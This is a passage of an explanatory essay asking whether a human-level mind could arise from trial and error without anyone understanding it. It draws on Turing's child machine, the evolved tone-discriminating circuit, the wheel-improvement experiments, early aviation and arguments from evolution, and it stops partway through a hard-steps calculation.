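# Can a human-level mind be built by trial and error alone, without anyone understanding how it works?

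## What exactly is being asked?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a simple machine with roughly the mental equipment of an infant, then educating it until it could think like an adult. That way, no one would have to write down how an adult thinks. His "child machine" raises a question on which researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) still disagree. Could people make a mind as capable as their own by setting up a process of trial and error and letting it run, or would they first have to work out what a mind is? Trial and error here means generating variations, scoring them and keeping the ones that score better, without needing to know why they do.

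Turing (1950) was partly trying to save labour. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and that at this rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation, even if they threw nothing away. So he considered how an adult mind is produced by its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that the first of these was small, guessing that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. Programmers would then need to write only a program like the child's brain, and could teach it the rest with about as much effort as it takes to teach a human child.

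Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He thought the process would be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to fix it. But diagnosing faults and designing remedies requires some understanding of the machine, so an experimenter who does this is no longer working by trial and error alone.

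Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) interprets the remark as an early recognition of a central difficulty of modern AI, which is that builders can steer a system's development from outside but only partly understand what happens inside it.

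### Two answers

Some researchers hold that a designer needs only a learner and a feedback signal, meaning the score or reward that a trial earns. Perhaps the boldest version of this view is the hypothesis by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton that "reward is enough". Wang's review of *Reward is Enough* describes the hypothesis as saying that a machine that learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible could come to show most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence, including language and social skill. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that designers should build in methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered.

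Silver has now founded a company to pursue this idea. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he left Google's AI laboratory to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a machine that works out the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the company's value at $5 billion.

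The other camp holds that a designer first needs a general theory of what intelligence is and how brains or machines achieve it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, compared AI researchers without such a theory to would-be aircraft builders who know only that birds somehow fly. The builders lack the concept of lift, so they don't see how a thing could fly without being much like a bird. The physicist David Deutsch, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, went further and argued that building a mind requires philosophical progress first.

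People often confuse these two claims. Deutsch claims that a human-level mind cannot be built without a theory of how it works. Yudkowsky is a famous advocate of theory, but he does not believe it is strictly necessary. Even in 2008, he argued only that working without it is slow, miserable and dangerous. He allowed that people could evolve an AI with enough computing power, though they might need a computer the size of the Moon. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to the book he later wrote with Nate Soares, says more bluntly that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that recent AI progress has not required much understanding either.

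When MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, reopened Yudkowsky's essay for discussion, a reader objected that people constantly build things they don't understand, and that this is routine in machine learning. The reader is plainly right about machine learning, but whether the objection answers the essay depends on what the reader and Yudkowsky each meant by "understand".

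### Four things "understanding" can mean

The word covers at least these:

- Understanding of the goal: being able to tell success from failure, or better from worse.
- Understanding of the process: knowing how the procedure that produces the system works.
- Understanding of the mechanism: knowing how the finished system produces its behaviour.
- A theory of intelligence: having a general account of what intelligence is and how anything achieves it.

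A sheepdog breeder two hundred years ago understood her goal, since she could watch young dogs work a flock and tell the good ones from the poor ones. She also understood the process well enough to follow it: mate the best workers, keep the most promising pups, and repeat. She had never heard of genes and couldn't explain why this worked. Her dogs improved even though she knew almost nothing about the mechanism, such as what in a dog's brain makes it crouch and circle, and might have had no answer if someone had asked her what intelligence is.

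Someone can also have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A modern geneticist may understand heredity far better than the breeder did and still be bad at choosing a pup. A neuroscientist might one day trace the crouch through every nerve of one dog, and so understand that mechanism completely, without having a theory that also covered crows and people.

In one respect, the comparison makes the learner-plus-feedback camp's case look stronger than it is. The breeder started with dogs that already had eyes, legs, memory and a hunter's instincts, and she only had to shift the balance among these traits. Someone who thinks theory must come first can accept everything about the breeder and reply that nobody has shown whether she could have built a dog from parts.

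Still, the case narrows the dispute. On both views, someone or something has to tell better from worse, and a human designer has to set up the procedure. The two camps disagree about whether anyone must also understand the mechanism, or have the theory, before such a mind can exist.

### The machinery in plain words

Five ideas from machine learning come up constantly in this argument.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a new number. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody sets by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces,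 although no programmer wrote a rule for either.

The usual way of finding good weights is gradient descent. The network produces an answer, and the training program measures the error. It then calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

Suppose a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01. The program lowers the weight by 0.02, to 0.48. It adjusts all the weights this way at once, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. This form of trial and error is better informed than evolution, because calculus gives the direction of each change, while evolution relies on chance mutations. But the calculation shows only that a change reduces the error, not what the weight is for.

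Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards that follow a system's own actions. Turing described a simple form of it, in which a reward makes whatever the machine just did more likely to happen again and a punishment makes it less likely. He also saw that a pupil taught only this way can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so finding one word in a vocabulary of a thousand takes about ten answers, and a poem of two hundred words takes about two thousand. Turing concluded that the teacher would also need an "unemotional" channel of communication, such as a language for giving instructions.

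In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. It is rewarded for winning, and its opponents get better as it does, so the designers need to supply the rules of the game but no expert for it to learn from. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and Go in 2017, learned this way.

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. The model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, piece by piece. When it guesses wrongly, the text supplies the right answer, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. This gives the model a far richer signal than a single punishment or reward would. Developers then refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences or on checks of whether mathematics or code is correct. Drechsler and Plump note that this differs from Turing's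 picture of an education, because the model first acquires broad abilities from the text and its makers work on its conduct mostly afterwards.

The people who run these procedures are in a position similar to the breeder's. They know the recipe exactly, because they wrote it, but they have a weaker grasp of why it works so well. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, credits many of the most striking advances to experiment and engineering, and leaves a comprehensive theory of reinforcement learning with large neural networks to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the mechanisms inside current models as poorly understood.

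### How much does "alone" allow?

Saying that a mind arose by trial and error alone could mean that it started with no built-in knowledge, or that it started with some and learned the rest. Built-in knowledge is whatever designers put into a system before it learns, including rules, architecture and a search method. Turing left the amount open, writing that one might make the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) connects Turing's comparison of a child's mind to a blank notebook with behaviourism, the dominant psychology of his day, and finds a similar "blank slate" outlook in much work on neural networks.

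A literal blank slate cannot learn, because a machine with nothing built in has no way to change in response to a score. Even Sutton, who wants to leave out simple ideas about space and objects, would build in methods of learning and search. So the serious disagreement is over how much a designer must build in, and whether choosing those parts well requires already having a theory of intelligence.

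A machine can also get human knowledge from its lessons. In a passage that *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) reproduces, Turing warned that a teacher could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that they shaped it into a form the teacher had already planned, and he called this "a gross form of cheating". Pretraining raises a milder version of the same worry. People wrote most of the billions of sentences used in it, and those sentences contain a good deal of what people have found out, though nobody arranges them to produce a planned design. According to The Decoder, Silver complains that language models are made from human knowledge and that this limits them. A person could accept that such a model learned by adjusting weights to reduce an error and still deny that trial and error alone produced its abilities.

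### What counts as a human-level mind

Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". Such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people don't agree on what it requires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to people defining it differently.

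Some definitions are based on work, such as one common in surveys of experts, which requires a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Others are based on mental abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and test for it with the kinds of task that psychologists set people; the AI systems of that year could do roughly half. François Chollet's definition, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises, measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given the knowledge and experience it already had. This matters for the meaning of "alone", because a machine gets less credit for a skill if its designers supplied most of it.

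*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to the idea of a human level because people differ enormously in talent, schooling and tools, and even a representative person is good mainly at the tasks that human life presents. Both points are fair, and they rule out a sharp boundary. But there can still be clear cases on either side, just as some people are clearly tall even though no exact height defines "tall".

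Whether such a mind would be conscious is a separate question. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an influential analysis of nine earlier definitions, which concluded that a general system need not be conscious or have feelings. According to the analysis, it must be able to learn new skills and should know when to ask a human for clarification.

Deutsch instead defines a person as a being that can create new explanations, and a program that lacked even one of the cognitive abilities characteristic of people would not qualify. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) similarly defines AGI by the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge. On this view, a system can be highly competent but have little intelligence, so passing any number of exams would not show that it is an AGI.

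Whether human-level AI already exists now depends on the definition chosen. Early in 2026 a group of researchers argued in the journal *Nature* that it does. According to EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců*, they held that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every conceivable task, a human-like biology or superiority to all of humanity. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on set tests do not prove flexibility in unfamiliar situations, which is what "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) originally meant. In September Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither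 man named a definition or a test.

The most useful standard for judging between the two camps is whether a system can do the full range of intellectual work people do, including finding new explanations. Leaving out explanations would leave untested the ability that Deutsch thinks no one can produce without a theory. The standard should not require consciousness, because no agreed test could show whether a machine had it.

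## How can trial and error produce something that works but that nobody understands?

In trial and error, the better candidates from each round become the starting point for the next. It is not obvious how this process could produce something complicated, because most random changes to a complicated thing make it worse.

### Finding a phrase by guessing

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a famous illustration in his book *The Blind Watchmaker*, which *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* retells. A monkey at a typewriter has to produce a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, counting the spaces, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space. That gives 27 possibilities for the first character, 27 for the second, and so on:

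27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰

A monkey typing 28 random characters at a time would need about 10^40 attempts, on average, to produce a particular 28-character phrase. Even at a billion attempts a second, this would take tens of trillions of times the age of the universe.

Now suppose that after each attempt a scorer marks the characters that are right, and the monkey keeps those and retypes only the others. Each wrong character has a 1 in 27 chance of coming right in any round. If k characters are still wrong, one of them comes right about every 27/k rounds. Adding up the waits from 28 wrong characters down to one gives:

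27 × (1/28 + 1/27 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 27 × 3.93 ≈ 106 rounds

This sum treats the characters as becoming correct one at a time. A more exact calculation gives about 105 rounds, more than half of which are needed to get the last four characters right. Each character takes 27 keystrokes on average, so the whole phrase takes about 28 × 27 = 756.

The second version differs from the first only in giving partial credit, and finer credit saves more attempts. If the scorer approved only whole words, the slowest to find would be METHINKS, whose eight letters would take about 27⁸, or 282 billion, attempts. At a billion attempts a second, that would take a little under five minutes. If the scorer approved only the complete phrase, the monkey could not keep any partial progress and would again need 10⁴⁰ attempts.

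Dawkins's own program copied the phrase repeatedly with occasional errors, then chose the copy that most resembled the target, however slightly, according to a passage quoted in *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* It didn't lock letters in place, so a copy could lose a correct letter, but such a copy was rarely chosen. The figure of 43 rounds often quoted with the example seems to come from this version, which tests many copies in every round.

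The scorer in this example already contains the answer, so the program can't discover anything that its author didn't type in. The example therefore shows only that keeping small improvements can turn an impossible search into an easy one. To show that trial and error can find something new, an experimenter needs a scorer that measures performance without holding a copy of the solution. The search in the example is also unusually easy because each letter counts separately, whereas improving one part of a machine can spoil another.

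### Why a search has to fit its problem

Keeping letters works because strings that share more letters with the target get higher scores. If someone shuffled all 10⁴⁰ scores at random among the strings, a high score would not help predict which other strings were good, and keeping letters would be no better than blind guessing.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind. They considered a finite list of candidates, each of which has one of a finite set of scores. A "problem" is a complete table giving every candidate its score, and a search method is any rule that picks the next untried candidate on the basis of the results so far. Their main theorem concerns the sum

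Σ P(scores seen | problem, number of trials, method)

taken over every possible problem. For any particular sequence of scores and any number of trials, the sum is the same whichever method one uses. So every method has the same average performance.

Averaged over every possible table of scores, a method that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse scores or one that picks at random. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which makes eight possible tables. A searcher tries A and it scores 1, which leaves four tables. B scores 1 in two of those four, and so does C, so the result for A gives the searcher no reason to prefer B to C, or to expect either of them to be good. The same holds for tables of any size, provided that all of them count equally.

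This does not rule out producing something impressive by trial and error. Almost all of the tables in that average are as patternless as the shuffled phrase scores, but the problems people care about usually have some pattern. Two slightly different wings, for example, tend to fly about equally well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the practical importance of such theorems depends on which problems actually arise and how well a learner's built-in preferences match them. A general preference for simple patterns is enough to learn from data that are simple.

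Someone who thinks designers need a theory first could still find support in Wolpert and Macready's paper. They insist that the existence of a pattern doesn't by itself justify choosing any particular method. To justify the choice in advance, the designer has to know what the pattern is and build that knowledge into the method. A good record so far doesn't formally guarantee future success either, because relying on it assumes another pattern, between the method's past and future performance.

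A method can still succeed even if nobody could justify it beforehand. In Wolpert and Macready's geometrical picture, a method's performance depends on how closely it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. If nobody has supplied the relevant knowledge, success depends on what they call a "fortuitous matching". A lucky match finds good candidates as fast as a planned one. Even planning a match can require far less knowledge than understanding the solution. For example, someone could choose the letter-keeping method because she knew that each letter was scored separately, without knowing the phrase or any English.

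Sterkenburg (2022) similarly argues in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that any procedure that goes mechanically from data to conclusions must have an "inductive bias", a tendency to favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. But many standard learning methods also take a model of the problem as an input, and a user can justify the method relative to that model. The theorems fit the earlier point that a blank slate cannot learn, but they don't require the built-in knowledge to come from a theory. A designer may guess it, or an earlier round of trial and error may have produced it, as natural selection did for animals.

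### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment at the University of Sussex. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz square-wave tone from a 10 kilohertz one, putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic units, or cells, which a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. The scorer measured performance and did not contain a solution.

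Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no outside components that could time the waves, either of which would have made the task easy. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the cells had to distinguish waves with periods about a hundred thousand times longer, which many people thought was impossible.

He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. It took 1,800 bits to specify what these hundred cells did and how they connected, so the number of possible settings has 542 digits. The program started with fifty random strings of bits. It loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. A circuit scored well if its average voltage for one tone differed greatly from its average for the other. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It bred the other 49 mostly from high scorers, often combining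 the bits of two parents and flipping two or three bits at random.

None of the first fifty circuits could do the task. The best put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise in the measurement. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100, it gave an almost perfectly steady 5 volts for the lower tone but still copied the higher one. Later generations lost this tidy behaviour and produced waveforms that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last occasional spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run covered 5,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 tests, and took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

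Partial credit mattered here, as in the phrase search. Thompson's earlier experiments had failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a digital 0. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that just passed its input through would get zero. Without that correction, small measurement effects caused the search to get stuck on these useless circuits. So Thompson had to understand the goal well, and he needed skill to turn it into a usable score.

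Thompson understood the resulting circuit much less. To find out which cells it used, he fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without harming its performance. This left 32 cells that mattered. Some of them had no connected path through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their values. One cell's output went nowhere, but holding it constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic effects.

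Later tests partly explained this. The unconnected cells lie along the routes of important signals and seem to alter their timing slightly. But computer simulations never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, and a copy built from separate small chips didn't work. The core of the timing mechanism remained unexplained.

Thompson argues that evolution could find such a circuit, when an engineer could not, because it was free of the limits engineers impose on their designs. To design the circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon involved. That is impractical, so engineers break a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and then combine them into larger blocks. These limits make ordinary circuits understandable, but they also exclude a vast number of circuits that would work. A search that scores only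 behaviour can use any physical effect that raises the score, including effects that engineers normally try to suppress, and nothing in the score favours separate parts with separate jobs.

The same freedom made the circuit fragile. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. But another member of the population was almost perfect there, and another hundred generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only robust designs would score well. This would be sensible and requires no understanding of the mechanism, but someone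 has to anticipate which conditions will matter. Evolved hardware hadn't become mainstream by 2021, according to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*.

A defender of theory can also point out that Thompson started with a chip made by engineers who understood electronics very well and had ensured that no string of bits could damage it. Still, the evolved circuit used the chip's cells as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, which those engineers had not intended, so their knowledge doesn't explain how it worked. The experiment is good evidence that people can get a working device without understanding its mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about minds, because telling two tones apart is a small task that can be reached through gradual improvements.

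### How much does a tinkerer need to know?

Unlike Thompson's program, a person who tinkers usually has some idea of why a change might help. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how much such ideas contribute to technology. They asked French students to improve a wheel that rolled down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be moved to any of twelve positions, which gave 20,736 possible arrangements.

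The students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first could see the previous person's last two arrangements and the speeds those arrangements reached, so they could start from what had worked before.

Two things determined the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and a centre of mass that starts high and to one side can give it a better initial push. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

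Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The average score on the test of understanding barely changed, going from 4.60 out of ten to 4.47. Guessing at random would have scored about 3.3, because each question offered three answers.

In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory of the wheel and pass it on. Their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, while the rest received one that covered a single factor or neither. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, so they had less chance to notice what the theory had left out.

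In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that, unlike in the original, understanding increased as the wheels improved. They take this as evidence that "technical reasoning", the ability to reason about how physical things behave, helps people acquire and improve technology.

They suspected that the original test had hidden this increase. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their account of how the study came about, they point out that every question had offered "no difference" as an answer, which was always wrong. A student who assumed that all three answers were equally common might choose it about a third of the time and lose marks even if they understood the wheel fairly well. For the new study, they removed that option, used 24-question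 tests, and added a control group with no experience of the wheel.

A third run also showed signs of growing understanding. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tested ninety people in Gothenburg and graded their written theories from 0 to 4. Grades rose by about 0.4 per generation from the first person to the fourth, then fell for the fifth, who knew that nobody would read what they wrote. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the picture test were associated with neither. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare finished wheels, when they had practised building them.

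These later studies seriously weaken the claim that understanding didn't improve, but they don't establish that understanding made the wheels better. Someone who sees good designs and watches five more wheels roll will probably learn something about wheels, even if most of the progress comes from copying the fast ones. The chains that passed on theories are a more direct test of whether understanding helped, and in those chains the theories made no improvement. But so few of the theories were complete that we can learn little from the experiment about what a good theory would have done.

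Reasoning also guided the students' search to some extent. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports an objection from the researcher Morin that students avoided arrangements that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Derex's team accepts that human intelligence plays some part. In a separate reply to the technical-reasoning view, *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd agree that people reason about technology in complex ways, but object that this view neglects the time and energy each person would need to acquire skills without special abilities for learning from others. The two sides disagree mainly about how much reasoning contributes. The students knew what counted as success and partly understood the mechanism, but keeping good wheels allowed a chain to get further than that understanding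 would have suggested.

### Steam engines and aeroplanes

The steam engine is a common example of an invention that worked before scientists had a theory to explain it. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water from a mine in 1712, but physicists didn't formulate the laws of thermodynamics, which govern how heat can become work, until around 1850. Engineers greatly improved the engine in the meantime. In the 1770s, for example, John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, varied its parts one at a time, and used what he learned to build engines that did roughly twice as much work with the same amount of coal.

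These engineers lacked a general theory of heat, but they knew a good deal about the mechanism. Newcomen's design relied on the fact that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum, into which the atmosphere will push a piston. James Watt worked out that each stroke of Newcomen's engine wasted heat by cooling the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to warm again. He added a separate chamber for condensing the steam, so the cylinder could stay hot. Smeaton's experiments come closest to trial and error, but even he chose sensible things to vary. The steam engine is therefore good evidence that builders can succeed before anyone has the general theory, but poor evidence that they can do so without understanding the mechanism.

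The Wright brothers seem to support the other side, because they stopped to take measurements before they built a successful aeroplane. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated. The formula of the time was:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The number k describes the pressure of moving air. Its usual value, 0.005 in the units of the day, came from a table Smeaton published in 1759. The true value is about 0.0033, so this error alone made the predicted lift about 50% too high.

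Late in 1901 the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of model wings of many shapes. These measurements helped them choose a much better wing for their 1902 glider and later design propellers, which they treated as rotating wings. They made their first powered flights in December 1903.

A reader commenting on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay that calls for a science of artificial minds, describes the Wright brothers' work as a "glider capability grind". The reader says the brothers followed the published aerodynamics until they realised that much of it was wrong, then built their own database. This is a fair description of the order of events, and the brothers didn't wait for a complete theory. Mathematicians were only beginning to explain lift in terms of air circulating around a wing, and the Wrights did not use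 that work.

But the brothers could use their tables to separate the effect of a wing's shape from the effects of the wind and the pilot, and to predict how a wing would behave before they built it. This gave them a partial understanding of the mechanism, rather than just a record of which gliders had flown well, even without a theory of why wings lift. Yudkowsky's would-be aircraft builders, who know only that birds fly, have neither a partial understanding nor a theory.

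The Wrights needed this knowledge partly because their trials were slow and dangerous. A full-sized glider took months to prepare, and a crash could kill the pilot, as one had killed the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal in 1896. When a flight was disappointing, they couldn't tell from it which number in the calculation was wrong. The wind tunnel let them run many quick, safe trials and measure the results precisely. Thompson didn't need to understand his circuit because he could run trials like these from the start. Each test took five seconds, a bad circuit did no harm, and even a slight improvement showed up in the voltage.

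## Does evolution show that a mind can arise without a designer who understands it?

Thompson's circuit could only tell two tones apart, but trial and error has also produced human beings. People who doubt that a designer needs a theory of intelligence often appeal to this fact. Their argument runs:

1. Natural selection doesn't understand anything.
2. Natural selection produced human minds.
3. So a human mind can come into existence without a designer who understands how minds work.

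A Victorian critic thought Charles Darwin's theory absurd because it made "Absolute Ignorance" the craftsman behind living things, as if, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), agrees that the theory implies this, and thinks the theory is true. Dennett gives the critic's name as MacKenzie and the year as 1868, but the critic was evidently Robert Mackenzie Beverley, whose *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* came out in 1867. Beverley attacked Darwinian theory anonymously, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Robert Mackenzie Beverley*.

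Dennett finds a similar inversion in Turing's work. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and many had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension", and he finds it in animals too. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to understand why this helps.

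The maker lacks understanding in Darwin's case, whereas Turing's example is a machine that lacks it. The argument about minds requires only that the maker lack understanding, since human beings do understand things. Dennett defends the idea that comprehension could come from a process that has none by arguing that comprehension comes in degrees. A living cell works because of vast numbers of proteins that understand nothing, and he sees no reason why comprehension should be the one ability of living things that can't arise from parts without it.

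The second premise needs a small correction. Natural selection produced brains that can learn from other people, but an adult mind also owes a great deal to language and culture. Dennett himself treats these as a major turning point, because they let people learn quickly what others had worked out slowly. Some of those others understood what they were teaching, but none had a theory of how minds work, so the correction doesn't support the view that a mind can arise only if someone has such a theory.

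Natural selection involved none of the four kinds of understanding distinguished earlier. Even the goal was not understood, because organisms were selected for survival and reproduction, and nothing was aiming at a mind. Evolution therefore does show that a mind can arise without a designer who understands it. Deutsch accepts that people evolved from creatures that were not people, so his claim that a mind requires a theory has to be about what people can build.

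### From "it happened" to "people can do it"

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) summarizes his argument this way.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways to defend the second of these claims. One is to argue that a problem solved by a blind process can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. This relies on optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence. It also doesn't particularly support trial and error, because the engineers might work out a theory first.

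The other defence is that people will be able to run something like evolution on computers fast enough to get comparable results within a human lifetime. This does support building a mind by trial and error. But it requires an enormous amount of computing, and both defences assume that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

People can't tell how likely evolution is to produce intelligence just by noticing that they evolved. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who evolves and asks the question will find that it arose on their own planet. Similarly, interviewing only lottery winners wouldn't reveal the odds of winning. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for anyone to make an observation distort what they can learn from it.

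Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and learn that its number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

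One approach, the Self-Sampling Assumption, tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was only 1 in 100. So:

P(heads) = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

A rival approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, under which you should favour possibilities where more people exist. Before you learn your room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because a hundred times as many people would exist if the coin landed tails. Learning that your number is low exactly cancels this advantage, so heads and tails become equally likely.

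The choice greatly affects the argument from evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe should contain vastly more people in our position, so the Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that it would do so even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will reasonably distrust a principle that can outweigh such strong biological evidence.

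Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that we evolved is, alone, almost no evidence of how hard it was for us to evolve. But other facts about life on Earth can help us estimate that difficulty.

### Evidence from other animals and from timing

Because of the selection effect, observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. If they do, this is evidence that the abilities those animals share were not extremely hard to evolve.

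The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants split from our lineage more recently and show some abilities comparable to those of apes.

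These examples of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, make it unlikely that learning, memory and tool use were the great obstacle. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists three possibilities that remain: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or the worm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on. These are hard to tell apart because humans are the only surviving example of a human-level mind. The lack of other examples may be little evidence that such minds are hard to evolve, since the first species to reach this level might prevent others from doing so.

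When people appeared is also informative. Suppose evolving intelligence required several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking a series of locks by trial and error within an hour, when you hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes a million years to pick will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours, because both had to open within the hour.

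In this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Suppose that Earth's habitable period is 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Then people appeared four-fifths of the way through, and among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears at least this early is:

(4.4 ÷ 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

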